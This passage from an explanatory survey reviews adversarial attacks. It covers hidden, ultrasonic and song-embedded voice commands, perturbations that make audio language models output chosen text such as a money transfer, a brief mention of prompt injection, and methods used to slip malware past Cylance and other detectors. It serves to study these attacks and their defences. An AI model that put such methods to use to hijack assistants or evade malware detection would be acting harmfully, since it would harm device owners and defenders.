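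Abdullah and colleagues attribute the failures between copies with the same starting point to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics cards calculate. In a much easier test, the target was the model's second most likely transcript of the original audio, such as "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". There, 6.5% of files with faint perturbations transferred, as did 40% of those with stronger ones.

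Abdullah and colleagues suspected one exception, that attacks might transfer from a public model to a company's further-trained version of it. *TransferBreaker* tested this case with four public models and three languages. Perturbations meant to garble the transcript raised the private versions' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The private versions remained vulnerable even after 1,000 hours of further training.

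A company can defend itself by including such perturbations in its training. The full *TransferBreaker* defence lowered the error rate under attack to 27.8%, while the error rate on unaltered speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. But when the attacker knew the defence and trained a surrogate the same way, error rates in Polish and Portuguese went back up to between 37% and 49%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Abdullah and colleagues counted only exact copies of a chosen sentence, whereas any mistake adds to a word error rate. A sentence can be transcribed wrongly in many ways, so two models can both fail on the same file without producing the same text.

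#### Changing the features instead of the samples

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, report a garbling attack that transfers even between models of different designs. They argue that perturbations of individual audio samples fit one model too closely, so their attack perturbs features of the speech instead. An encoder, a network trained on large amounts of speech, converts each frame of the recording into a list of features. The attack adds a perturbation limited to 10% of the features' overall size, and a second network, a vocoder, turns the altered features back into sound. Over 50 steps, the attack adjusts the perturbation to make the correct transcript less likely under Whisper-small, the surrogate model, with penalties for jittery features and too much high-frequency energy.

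The word error rate on Whisper-small rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. The same files caused error rates of 52.96% on Whisper-large and about 40% on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two recognisers with a different design. On average, the error rates were 26.6 percentage points higher than those from the strongest rival method. A version without the attack's main objective produced an error rate of only 6.6%, so rebuilding the sound did not cause the errors.

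The attack also withstood defences that stopped others. The table gives word error rates on Whisper-small for English speech.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 6.45% |
| *Muting Whisper* | 99.52% | 6.11% | 7.52% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack on the samples | 78.84% | 30.29% | 42.04% |
| Liao and colleagues | 75.43% | 71.26% | 68.39% |

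The silencing sound is the most effective of these attacks on an undefended model but nearly useless on a defended one. Liao and colleagues' attack remains almost as effective on a defended model. It penalises energy above 6 kilohertz, which may be why a filter that removes high frequencies does so little to stop it. However, the adversarial training in these tests perturbed the audio samples, and the paper does not report how a model would perform after training on altered features.

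Ten volunteers compared altered clips with the originals and could not tell them apart in 86% of cases. When they transcribed the altered speech, their error rate was 5.47%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of recognisers, relied on one encoder and one vocoder, and need larger listening studies. They leave testing commercial services to future work. Their attack can cause transcription errors but cannot make a recogniser write a chosen sentence.

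#### Short commands in songs

Fang and colleagues did get commercial services to transcribe chosen phrases. They hid ten short commands, such as "open the door", in songs and submitted the files to services run by Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. All ten commands worked on all four services, and the team made no queries while preparing the files. Twenty more commands also worked. In the same test, files made with Carlini and Wagner's method failed every time, as Abdullah and colleagues would have predicted.

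The new method starts with a synthetic voice speaking the command. It mixes this voice into the song at the lowest volume at which four surrogate models, of several designs, all transcribe the command. It then optimises the added sound to be less noticeable while ensuring that all four still transcribe the command. This takes about ten minutes per file on one graphics card.

The result is less surprising because the attack starts with a song that really does contain a faint spoken command, so a recogniser that writes the command down is not entirely wrong. Fang and colleagues also noticed that the attack seemed to transfer better to more accurate recognisers, which would make sense if those were better at picking out faint speech. Of the people who listened through headphones, 46% noticed speech in the background, and they could make out 23% of the commands after hearing them twice. Most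 people who listened through a laptop's speakers heard only noise and recognised less than 4% of the commands.

The success rate is generous too, because a command counted as a success if at least one altered file worked. The rate is therefore relevant to an attacker who can try several files, but it overstates the chances of one who can try only once. The results also don't show that a full sentence would transfer, since the longest command was seven words.

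In other tests on commercial services, transfer was uneven. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which speakers can use to prevent automatic transcription of their words. It worked well on four commercial services, while three rival methods each did well on some and badly on others. A service can also change without notice. One older method failed on all ten commands with Alibaba's recogniser, and Fang and colleagues suspect an update was responsible. Even within the Whisper family, Wong and Shen's silencing sounds had no effect when transferred from one model size to the other.

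### What a wrong transcript is worth

Computing adds little to the cost. If a graphics card costs $1 an hour, Liao and colleagues' attack, which takes ten seconds per clip, costs about 0.3 cents, and Fang and colleagues' costs about 17 cents. The income is much harder to estimate because nobody seems to have published how much an attacker earns from a wrong transcript, so the amounts below are only illustrations.

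Making a system transcribe a chosen sentence is the most impressive result, but it may be the hardest to make money from. The recording still contains the original words, so anyone who plays it will hear that the transcript is wrong. An employee who wants the minutes of a meeting to include an approval that nobody gave could edit the minutes instead. A transcribed command such as "open the door" is valuable only when software acts on it, as a voice assistant does.

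Garbling has more obvious uses, because organisations use transcripts to search through more speech than people have time to hear. Abdullah and colleagues mention telephone surveillance, where callers would want the software to fail but the person at the other end to understand them. A fraudster who uploads video advertisements might want to hide a banned word from a platform's filter. Suppose an advertisement that gets through earns $50 and a blocked one costs the fraudster a $10 account. If we ignore computing, which costs a fraction of a cent, the fraudster breaks even when 10/60, or 16.7%, of the advertisements get through.

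Liao and colleagues' error rate of 53% on Whisper-large is much higher, but it applies to each use of the word, and the filter needs to find the word only once. If the advertisement uses it five times and the errors are independent, all five come out wrong only 0.53⁵ = 4% of the time, and the average attempt loses about $7.50. If the word occurs only once, the attack succeeds 53% of the time and earns an average of $21.80. However, a fraudster who can cut five uses to one can probably replace the last one with a euphemism, which makes the perturbation unnecessary.

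Emptying the whole transcript would hide every use at once, but a platform could catch that with a simple rule that flags videos with speech but an empty transcript.

An attack that slows transcription costs the victim money but earns the attacker none, so it would mainly appeal to a competitor or an extortionist. The attacker also has to run a similar model many times to make a file that slows the victim's model once. Unless the same file works repeatedly, the attack may cost the attacker more than the victim.

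The people with the most reason to garble a transcript may be those who want privacy rather than money, such as AudioShield's intended users. Encryption protects a call from eavesdroppers but not from the meeting service that transcribes it. Mumbling or loud background noise would confuse the other participants as well as the software. A perturbation that affects only the software is worth whatever the speaker would pay to keep the conversation out of a searchable record.

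## Sounds played to voice assistants

To give a voice assistant a command, an attacker has to play a sound near its microphone rather than send it an audio file. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all change the sound before it reaches the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings fooled DeepSpeech every time as files but never worked over the air. Other attacks do work over the air, although one of the best known doesn't fool the recogniser.

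### What a room does to a perturbation

A sound played through the air weakens with distance, mixes with other noise and bounces off walls and furniture, so the microphone picks up many delayed copies of it, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The microphone adds some random noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) found that their optimisation often produced sudden spikes, which a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce.

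Let s = x + d be the sound that the attacker plays, and let k count its samples. The microphone then records

y[k] = h[0]s[k] + h[1]s[k−1] + h[2]s[k−2] + … + n[k],

where n is noise and the list h describes the room. Each h[j] gives the strength of the sound that arrives j samples after the direct sound. This operation is called convolution, and it treats the room as a filter.

Suppose a room has a single echo, which travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound and arrives at 40% of its strength. Sound covers 3.4 metres in a hundredth of a second, or 160 samples at 16,000 samples a second, so when s is played the microphone receives y[k] = s[k] + 0.4s[k−160]. If the attacker's perturbation is +0.010 at one sample and was −0.030 a hundredth of a second earlier, it reaches the microphone as 0.010 − 0.012 = −0.002, which lowers a sample the attacker meant to raise. A real room has thousands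 of echoes, and their delays change when somebody moves the phone.

The attacker rarely knows h, but can simulate many rooms and look for one perturbation that works in all of them. With R rooms, the search minimises

loss(h₁ * (x + d), t) + … + loss(h_R * (x + d), t),

where * stands for convolution and t is the sentence the attacker wants. Convolution consists only of multiplying and adding, so the attacker can compute gradients through it as easily as through the model.

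Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, used more than 700 simulated rooms. Each room was a box with a curtain along one wall and a smaller box inside to represent a sofa. The program varied the positions of the walls, the loudspeaker and the microphone. It simulated the loudspeaker and the microphone with identical filters that pass only frequencies between 50 and 8,000 hertz. Wav2Vec divides sound into short windows, and nobody can predict where they will fall in a live recording, so the program also shifted the sound by a random amount at every step.

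Protopopov played the best result ten times through a small portable speaker and recorded it on a laptop. Wav2Vec returned the exact target sentence four times. It never did so without the simulated rooms, and 87% of the words were then wrong. Leaving out the two filters reduced the successes to two in ten, and leaving out the shifts reduced them to one in ten, but those differences could be due to chance with so few plays.

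The sound was still audible as noise. The search included a masking penalty much like Qin and colleagues', whose weight was meant to rise from 0 to 1 but had reached only 0.15 after 11.5 hours. Protopopov gave up on higher values because the number of steps grew exponentially. Surprisingly, the version with no penalty never produced the exact sentence. But that version took only an hour to make, so the improvement may be due more to the longer search than to the penalty.

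### Speech that only a machine understands

Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands so much that a person would hear noise, rather than hiding them in ordinary sound. Their program computed the features that a recogniser extracts from a command, then built a new sound from those features. This sound kept the information the recogniser uses but lost much of what people need to understand speech. An attacker who does not know the recogniser's settings can try several, submit each resulting sound to the recogniser, and keep one that it transcribes correctly but people cannot understand.

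The group played three such commands through loudspeakers to two phones running Google's assistant. The phones were about three metres away, in a conference room with added background noise. Online workers transcribed the same sounds and could replay them.

| Command | Phones, normal speech | Phones, distorted | People, normal speech | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 89% | 22% |
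| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 87% | 94% |

The last command failed because more people understood the distorted version than the normal one. The researchers had thought the distorted version unintelligible, but they already knew what it said. An attacker also needs both the wake phrase and the instruction to work. If the two succeed independently, "OK Google, turn on airplane mode" works 0.95 × 0.45 = 43% of the time. The phones did not recognise any speech from more than 3.5 metres away.

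The group did better with white-box access to CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser of an older design without a neural network. A speaker may spend a dozen frames on each speech sound. The attack used about four, which left the sounds recognisable to Sphinx but too short for people to understand. The program played each candidate sound in a real room instead of simulating one, recorded it, measured how far its features were from the intended ones and corrected for the difference. Producing one command took 32 hours. Sphinx then recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away in a quiet room, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning.

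The attacker needs those 32 hours only once and can then replay the finished file. However, the group tuned the file for one loudspeaker. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) saw this dependence on particular models and equipment as the main obstacle to practical use. They developed four kinds of distortion that leave the features almost unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model will process them.

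### Commands in ultrasound

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2017) presents a command that nobody can hear, which avoids the attention that even an unintelligible noise may attract. The attacker shifts a spoken command to frequencies above 20 kilohertz, the upper limit of human hearing, and the microphone shifts it back.

An ideal microphone would produce a voltage proportional to the sound. A real one also responds slightly to the sound's square:

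output = a × s + b × s²,

where b is much smaller than a. Suppose a loudspeaker plays two tones together, at 25 and 26 kilohertz. Squaring their sum multiplies one tone by the other, and since

2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B),

the product contains a tone at 1 kilohertz and another at 51. The microphone's circuits filter out everything above the range of hearing and keep the 1-kilohertz tone, which was never in the room.

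The same thing happens with speech. Let m be the recorded command and let the loudspeaker play s = (1 + m) × cos(2πfu), where u is time and f is an ultrasonic frequency. Then

s² = ½(1 + 2m + m²) × (1 + cos(4πfu)).

After the filter removes the ultrasound, b × (½ + m + ½m²) remains. The middle term is the command, the constant ½ makes no sound, and the last term is a mild distortion if m is small.

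The recogniser therefore receives a fairly clean recording of speech and transcribes it correctly. This is not an adversarial example by the definition used here, and the attacker needs no surrogate model, gradients or queries. The method worked on Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Cortana and Samsung's and Huawei's assistants.

The attack needs an ultrasonic loudspeaker close to the target, and it reached an Amazon Echo from only about five feet (1.5 metres). Better hardware can also stop it. *CommanderSong* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) mentions the iPhone 6 Plus as a phone whose microphone suppresses such signals. A filter has to remove the ultrasound before the microphone squares the signal, because afterwards the command occupies the same frequencies as ordinary speech.

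### Commands in songs

Yuan and colleagues wanted a sound that ordinary loudspeakers could play and that listeners would not question, so they hid commands in music. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser whose parameters they knew. Kaldi's first stage assigns each slice of sound to one of many classes of speech sound. The group altered a song until it produced the same sequence of classes as a clear recording of the command. They added random noise while altering the song to prepare it for playback.

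The researchers made over 200 such songs. Kaldi transcribed the command every time from the file and 96% of the time from a recording of the song played aloud. None of more than 200 listeners identified a command. The researchers accepted lower reliability to keep the music intact, because a two-second command can appear several times in one song and only has to work once. Some songs also worked against iFLYTEK, a commercial Chinese recogniser. Unlike ultrasound, an altered song can reach many homes through YouTube or the radio.

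*Devil's Whisper* extended the idea to assistants whose models are secret. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used synthetic voices to speak the target commands, varied the speed and background noise, and submitted the recordings to the assistant maker's speech-to-text service. They trained a small surrogate model on the transcripts from about 1,500 queries, then optimised each altered song against that surrogate and a larger public model in turn.

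Both models contributed to the attack's success. When the group trained the second model without the target's responses, one of four commands worked on Google Assistant and none on the Google Home speaker. When they used only one surrogate model, none worked on Google Home, even after they raised the number of queries to 5,100. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes a later method that needs no queries to attack voice-controlled devices.

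Chen and colleagues report that altered songs triggered 98% of 50 commands on two Google products, Amazon Echo, Microsoft Cortana and a simulated IBM device. A command counted as a success if any altered song triggered it at least twice in up to 30 plays, so a song that worked 7% of the time was enough. About three-quarters of the commands worked on more than a third of plays.

A smaller test is more useful for judging the method's value because it includes alternatives that take less effort. The group played eight commands ten times each, 5 to 15 centimetres from the device.

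| Sound | Plays that worked, out of 80 | Listeners who caught most of the command at first hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice alone | 80 | not tested |
| Synthetic voice audible over a song | 42 | 43% |
| Synthetic voice turned down relative to the song | 9 | not tested |
| *CommanderSong* | 0 | not tested |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 46 | 0% |

Hiding a command in a song as a perturbation was less reliable than speaking the command aloud. Its advantage was that no listeners understood the command, although two-thirds noticed noise in the music. Mixing a spoken command into a song with ordinary editing software worked about as often as the perturbation, but far more listeners understood it. When the voice was turned down to the perturbation's level, only one of the eight commands worked.

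The longest range in the wider tests was two metres, for turning off a light with an Echo, while a command to Cortana worked from 50 centimetres. Altered songs also worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019, but had stopped working by July. By then, only one of eight songs with a plainly audible voice worked on Siri, so the group suspects that Apple had made Siri ignore speech with music behind it. If so, the change that stopped the attack may have had nothing to do with adversarial examples.

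### Language models that take audio

In many newer assistants, a language model answers directly from the sound, without first transcribing it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues attacked one such model, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, with white-box access in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025, published at EACL 2026). They optimised a few seconds of noise to make the model output a chosen text, such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X".

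The noises worked every time when given to the model as files. To test them over the air, the group played them on a laptop and recorded them on an iPhone. Noise optimised without allowing for playback and recording never worked in this test. Applying random time shifts during the search did not help, with or without added noise. Randomly removing frequency bands as well as applying the shifts raised the success rate to 70%, and including added noise too raised it to 100%. The search never simulated a room, so an attacker may not need to simulate hundreds of rooms, at least for this model and a target this simple.

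The 100% figure is based on outputs sampled from the model with ten random seeds, and the paper describes no tests in different rooms or at different distances. The group did not connect the model to a calendar or a bank account, and counted an attack as successful if the right words appeared in the model's output. They acknowledge that a real assistant would have a separate detector for its wake phrase and might ask for a password before a payment. They call the noise stealthy but report no listening test.

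Ordinary audio processing stopped the attack, but instructing the model to ignore background noise did not. Changing the recording's sample rate by 20% was enough, as was passing it through EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. The group expects that an attacker who knew about such a processing step could include it in the search.

Silencing these models takes longer sounds than silencing Whisper did. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a 0.64-second clip placed before the speech never silenced Qwen2-Audio, but a 3.2-second clip did so almost every time. The same clip usually worked even when the user's written instruction differed from the one used in training. Against Granite-Speech, an IBM model, it worked 98.5% of the time when the model always chose the likeliest next word, but only 46%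 of the time when it compared several candidate answers. The group also made clips designed to silence only speakers of a particular gender or language. In all these tests, the models received the sounds as audio files.

### Garbling speech as somebody talks

An attacker who wants to disrupt live speech can't wait to hear each word, because the speaker will have finished saying it before software can compute a perturbation. *Hearing the Unspoken* presents a system that predicts what the speaker will say next. It listens for one to four seconds, transcribes what it has heard and has a language model continue the sentence. A neural network then uses the audio and the predicted text to generate a three-second perturbation for the speech that follows.

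In the best case this raised Wav2Vec's word error rate from 2% to 35.6%, but that figure assumes the computation takes no time, when it takes about 0.6 seconds. With a delay of half a second or a second, the error rate ranged from 11% to 21% and averaged 18.1%. The same system without any text averaged 15.6%. A fixed perturbation, computed in advance and added to anybody's speech, averaged 13.1%. Under realistic conditions, listening and predicting add five percentage points to the error rate an attacker can get by playing the same noise to everyone.

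The prediction does not have to be right. With no delay, the version that guessed caused more errors than a version that received the recogniser's transcript of the upcoming words. The researchers added all the perturbations to files and left playing them in a room to future work, so a working device could be less effective.

### What a hijacked command earns

When Carlini and colleagues presented their work in 2016, they gave two examples of commands that would make money. One sends a text message to a premium-rate number, whose owner receives part of the charge. The other was "pay John $100", which they offered as a future possibility.

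A confirmation step blocks both if the attacker cannot complete it. A spoken "yes" is useless, because the attacker can play that too. Carlini and colleagues considered asking the user to solve a spoken puzzle, but Google's recogniser transcribed more than two-thirds of one popular set of puzzles perfectly. Checking whose voice it is helps more, though an attacker may have a clone of the owner's voice. Requiring a tap on the screen is simple and effective, but less convenient. A beep or a light inconveniences the owner less, but it only helps if the owner is present, pays attention and can undo the command.

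The attacker must also get a loudspeaker close to the device, which limits when a hidden command is worth the trouble. The perturbation helps only when somebody can hear the device but isn't looking at it. An ordinary spoken command works better if the owner is out of earshot, and even a silent command is likely to attract attention if the owner is watching the screen.

Suppose a thief plays a command that sends $50. *Devil's Whisper* worked on 46 of 80 plays, or 57.5%. The other figures here are invented. One assistant in ten pays without confirmation, half the payments survive the owner's complaint, and getting close to each phone takes time worth $2. The success rate is 0.575 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.9%, below the break-even rate of 2/50 = 4%, so the thief loses an average of 56 cents per attempt. If nobody hears it, a command in a plain voice succeeds 5% of the time and earns an average of 50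 cents per attempt, without the work of building a surrogate model.

A broadcast can reach voice assistants without anyone having to visit them. In April 2017, Burger King showed a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor dressed as an employee said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Viewers' Google Home speakers began to read out Wikipedia's article on the burger. Within hours, people had edited the article to add unpleasant ingredients, and Google had stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement. Burger King then released a new version that triggered the speakers again.

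The company used no perturbation and had no need for one, since it wanted people to notice. The news coverage was worth more than anything the speakers said. A thief would want to go unnoticed, but a broadcast that reached a million homes would give the assistant's maker a recording to block, and a bank could easily spot payments from many victims to the same account.

The crimes in the studies above are hypothetical, and there is no well-known case of a criminal making money from hidden commands. Such thefts could go undetected, because a victim would see only a strange charge and would be unlikely to suspect a song. But a profitable method that spread widely would probably have been discovered in the ten years since *Hidden Voice Commands* was published.

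Some assistants in 2026 can spend money from their users' accounts, which changes the hypothetical thief's expected earnings. If half of them paid without confirmation, the hidden command would succeed 14.4% of the time and earn $5.19 per attempt. But if the surrogate and the altered songs cost $20,000 to develop, the thief would have to approach more than 3,800 phones to recover the money. A command in a plain voice would earn $10.50 per attempt with no such development cost, wherever the thief could use it without anyone hearing.

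The thief can also attack the same assistants without sound. Many of them read their users' email and web pages, and may mistake instructions in that text for the user's own, a weakness known as prompt injection. A written instruction costs almost nothing to send and works from any distance. More capable assistants may therefore make hidden sounds less attractive to a thief who can use either method, even though they make hijacking more valuable.

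## Harmless text that fooled the Cylance antivirus product

The main limit on altering a malicious program is that it must still work afterwards. In 2019, two security researchers in Sydney added text from a computer game to malicious files. The added text did not stop the programs from working, and most of the files got past Cylance, an antivirus product built around a neural network.

### What a detector reads in a program file

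An antivirus product can run a suspicious program in an isolated environment and watch what it does, or it can use static detection, which judges the file from its contents without running it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that running programs takes more time and equipment, and that malware can check for a test environment before doing anything suspicious. Static detection usually comes first because it is faster and needs less equipment.

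*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts of a Windows program file. The file starts with headers, which specify what kind of computer the program needs and how Windows should load it. A table then lists the sections, the blocks that hold the program's code, variables and constants. Another table lists the functions the program borrows from Windows and other software. Some parts of the file do nothing on a modern computer. Most of the first header is there only for compatibility with a 1980s operating system, and compilers leave unused gaps between sections.

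EMBER, a public dataset and detector from 2018, is the usual test target in this research. The version that Demetrio and colleagues attacked turns each file into 2,381 numbers, including the file's size, the number of imported functions, the name and size of each section, and counts of text strings such as web addresses. The byte histogram, a group of 256 of these numbers, gives each possible byte value's share of the file. EMBER's classifier consists of many small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no checks to these numbers and adds a value to the score. In the group's tests, the classifier caught 95% of malware and wrongly flagged 3.9% of legitimate programs.

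MalConv, another common target, reads the first one or two megabytes of a file directly, without hand-designed features. Bytes are numbers from 0 to 255, but a larger number doesn't mean more of anything, so MalConv replaces each byte value with a list of eight numbers it learned in training. Filters scan these lists for patterns, and the network combines the strongest response from each filter into a probability that the file is malware. MalConv caught 69% of malware in the same tests, with 3.5% false alarms.

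### From features back to a program

Unlike a speech recogniser's formulas, EMBER's feature extraction has no gradient, and nobody can run it backwards. An attacker might calculate a list of 2,381 numbers that would pass as harmless, then find that no working program produces it. For example, the list might include ten fewer imported functions than the malware needs to encrypt its victim's files.

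Changes also affect features that the attacker did not intend to alter. To add a call to another Windows function, the attacker must supply valid parameters and refer to the library that contains it, and both alter other features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call these side-effect features. These features may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate their effect in advance.

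Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone who alters a real object has to define:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. Often the attacker can add content but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered program still does what the original did. No general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so in practice attackers rely on tests.
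- **Plausibility** means that the result looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives clean-up steps that involve no machine learning, such as deleting code that never runs.

They prove that an attack on a real program is possible only if some permitted change to its features would fool the model. That condition alone doesn't guarantee an attack, but it does if the attacker can also change every feature by any permitted amount, as with the pixels of a picture. Their attack copies working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. It took a few minutes per app on average and got past both a leading classifier and a version hardened against such attacks.

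Researchers still often test changes to features alone. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, alters the numbers that describe each app, keeping them within valid ranges, but does not build apps to match. The study warns against treating its results as direct estimates of how robust the detectors are.

### What Skylight found in Cylance

The two researchers, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, ran a company called Skylight Cyber. Cylance's product kept its model on the customer's computer, so the researchers could take it apart and score as many files as they liked. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a scoring scale from −1,000 for the most malicious files to +1,000 for the most harmless.

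The product measured about 7,000 features of each file, and its neural network turned them into a score. Many features depended on which strings of text the file contained. An attacker would have had to change other features, such as the number of sections, separately for each program, but anybody can add text to a file.

The researchers still had to find text that would make the model rate files as safer. Cylance had a separate mechanism that could override the model for a few dozen groups of programs, and one group was named after a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the model had once misclassified the game as malware, and that Cylance had both made an exception for it and retrained the model to classify it as safe. They could not confirm this, but when they added the game's text to malicious files, the files' scores rose dramatically.

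A simple linear detector shows why this can work. Suppose a positive score means malware, the opposite of Cylance's scale. Three suspicious features add 2, 1.5 and 1 to a file's score, and the constant b is −3, so the score is 1.5 and the detector flags the file. If an attacker adds 20 strings that are common in legitimate programs, each with a weight of −0.1, the score falls to −0.5 and the file passes, although all three suspicious features are still there.

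The researchers first tried a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows passwords. Adding the text raised its score from −852 to 999. They later cut the text to about 60 kilobytes by keeping only strings that the model recognised. The method worked on each of the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019. SecurityWeek reported a success rate of over 83% in a larger test of 384 malicious files. When the researchers added the text several times, 340 of the files (88.54%) passed as harmless. They also ran some of the altered programs on computers protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product stopped them.

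These files are adversarial examples in the strict sense because they were still malware. The attack was white-box but needed no gradients.

Lowd and Meek had published the trick in 2005, long before the product existed, as the "good word" attack. Like Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, it disguises spam with words typical of legitimate mail. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues repeated the attack in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) on two collections of email, with an attacker who knew the filter's weights. Seven words were enough to get every spam message past one filter, and four were enough for the other. Lowd and Meek's spammer had to guess the good words or find them with queries, while Skylight could check its text against the product's own list. Malware authors also don't have to worry, as spammers do, that readers might notice a string of irrelevant words at the end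 of a message.

### Three days to a patch

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, responded on 21 July. It said that the method was not universal and bypassed only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampering to the software that extracts features, made the model better at detecting when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

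The CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% from Cylance's internal tests. The Center judged that the attack would take little effort at either rate. It expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text, but predicted that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

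In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the updated product had detected every file in a test by the firm SE Labs. At BlackBerry's request, SE Labs had altered common malware using Skylight's technique and others. The result is good evidence that BlackBerry fixed the original flaw, but the company did not publish the number of files, and the test does not show whether untried methods would work. A day later, Skylight wrote that its technique still worked on the home edition, seven weeks after publication. It had not been able to check the business edition.

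The method's main advantage for an attacker was that the same text worked on almost any program. Skylight's researchers could already hide individual programs from antivirus products, but each one had taken time and expertise. The new method removed most of the engineering that Sophos's Konstantin Berlin had called the expensive part of an adversarial example. But every altered file contained the same text, which was the kind of watermark Berlin had described.

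Whether the trick would have made money depends on the victims. Suppose the research took two specialists a week and cost $10,000, and a criminal then sent malware to 100,000 people. If 2% of them used Cylance and 1% of those opened the file, the trick would matter for only 20 people. At an 85% success rate, it would produce 17 extra infections. At $200 each, those would bring in $3,400, about a third of the cost of the research. A criminal targeting one large company that used Cylance might gain far more from the same work. After publication, others could copy the trick without doing the research, so even the mass mailing would have been profitable until Cylance patched the product.

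### Letting an algorithm choose the harmless content

Skylight had to study one product closely to find text that it trusted. Demetrio and colleagues automated the search and needed only the detector's responses. Their attack, GAMMA, takes blocks of content from legitimate programs and looks for a combination that hides a given piece of malware. It minimises

F(s) = f(x + s) + λ × C(s),

where x is the malicious file, s is the added content, f is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and C is the number of added bytes. The weight λ (lambda) sets the price of size. If λ is one millionth, 100,000 extra bytes add 0.1 to F, so the attack accepts them only if they lower the detector's score by more than 0.1.

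The penalty matters because a program that suddenly grows by megabytes looks odd, and a simple file-size rule could catch it. The added content never runs, so the malware's behaviour stays the same and nobody has to test each version in an isolated environment.

GAMMA searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten random recipes, each specifying how much to take from each of 75 harmless blocks. It submits the resulting files, keeps the best recipes, combines pairs of them, makes a few random changes and repeats. The group tried this on 500 malicious files with a limit of about 500 queries per file. The table shows the results when GAMMA added the content as new sections.

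| Weight on size (λ) | EMBER: still detected | EMBER: content added | MalConv: still detected | MalConv: content added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| One millionth | 22% | 643 KB | 10% | 487 KB |
| One thousandth | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

An attacker who sees only the verdict can do nearly as well by starting with a large addition and shrinking it. With 30 queries per file, this left EMBER detecting 31% of the files and MalConv 4%, although the additions averaged about a megabyte. Each query took less than a second, so the search for each file took under half a minute. Random bytes had little effect on either model, which suggests that the harmless origin of the content mattered more than its size.

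The group then tested 200 files on VirusTotal, a website that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. It had optimised the additions against EMBER only, so this tested whether they also worked against other detectors. On average, 46.6 engines detected the original malware and 34.5 detected the altered files. One leading product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73%.

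Adding 50 kilobytes of random bytes reduced the average to 40.8 engines. An attacker could therefore get nearly half of GAMMA's effect on commercial products without a model, queries or any knowledge of machine learning. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, was less useful against the two research models, because the common packing tool the group tried made both more likely to flag programs as malware.

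### Seventy-eight thousand altered programs

EMBER dates from 2018, and attacks on it may reveal little about current antivirus products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack programs, including GAMMA, to alter two large collections of real malware. They kept the best version of each file, judged mainly by EMBER's score. Of the files that EMBER had originally detected, 98.35% in one collection and 92.20% in the other got past it after being altered.

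The leading commercial engines were much harder to fool. Košťál and Jureček selected ten products that had done well in a recent independent test and checked them through VirusTotal. Most resisted the altered files, but a few were less resilient. Some of the full set of 70 engines were highly vulnerable. Attacks optimised against EMBER transferred poorly to the commercial products, while those aimed at other models generally did better. The products may behave differently on a customer's computer, where they can use checks that VirusTotal leaves out.

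In an earlier test, AMG, one of the five attack programs, evaded EMBER 53.84% of the time. It had used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error, to learn which changes lowered EMBER's score. Against commercial products, it succeeded 2.31% of the time on average, compared with 11.65% for a version that chose its changes at random, so the training had made the attack worse against those products. By contrast, the developers of MalwareTotal, another of the five, reported evading two commercial products more than 92% of the time.

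EMBER also detected only 42.1% of the unaltered malware in the first collection, so an attacker would have evaded it more than half the time without changing a file. EMBER2024, a successor trained on newer files, detected 97.6%. Košťál and Jureček's attack programs had a relatively low success rate against it.

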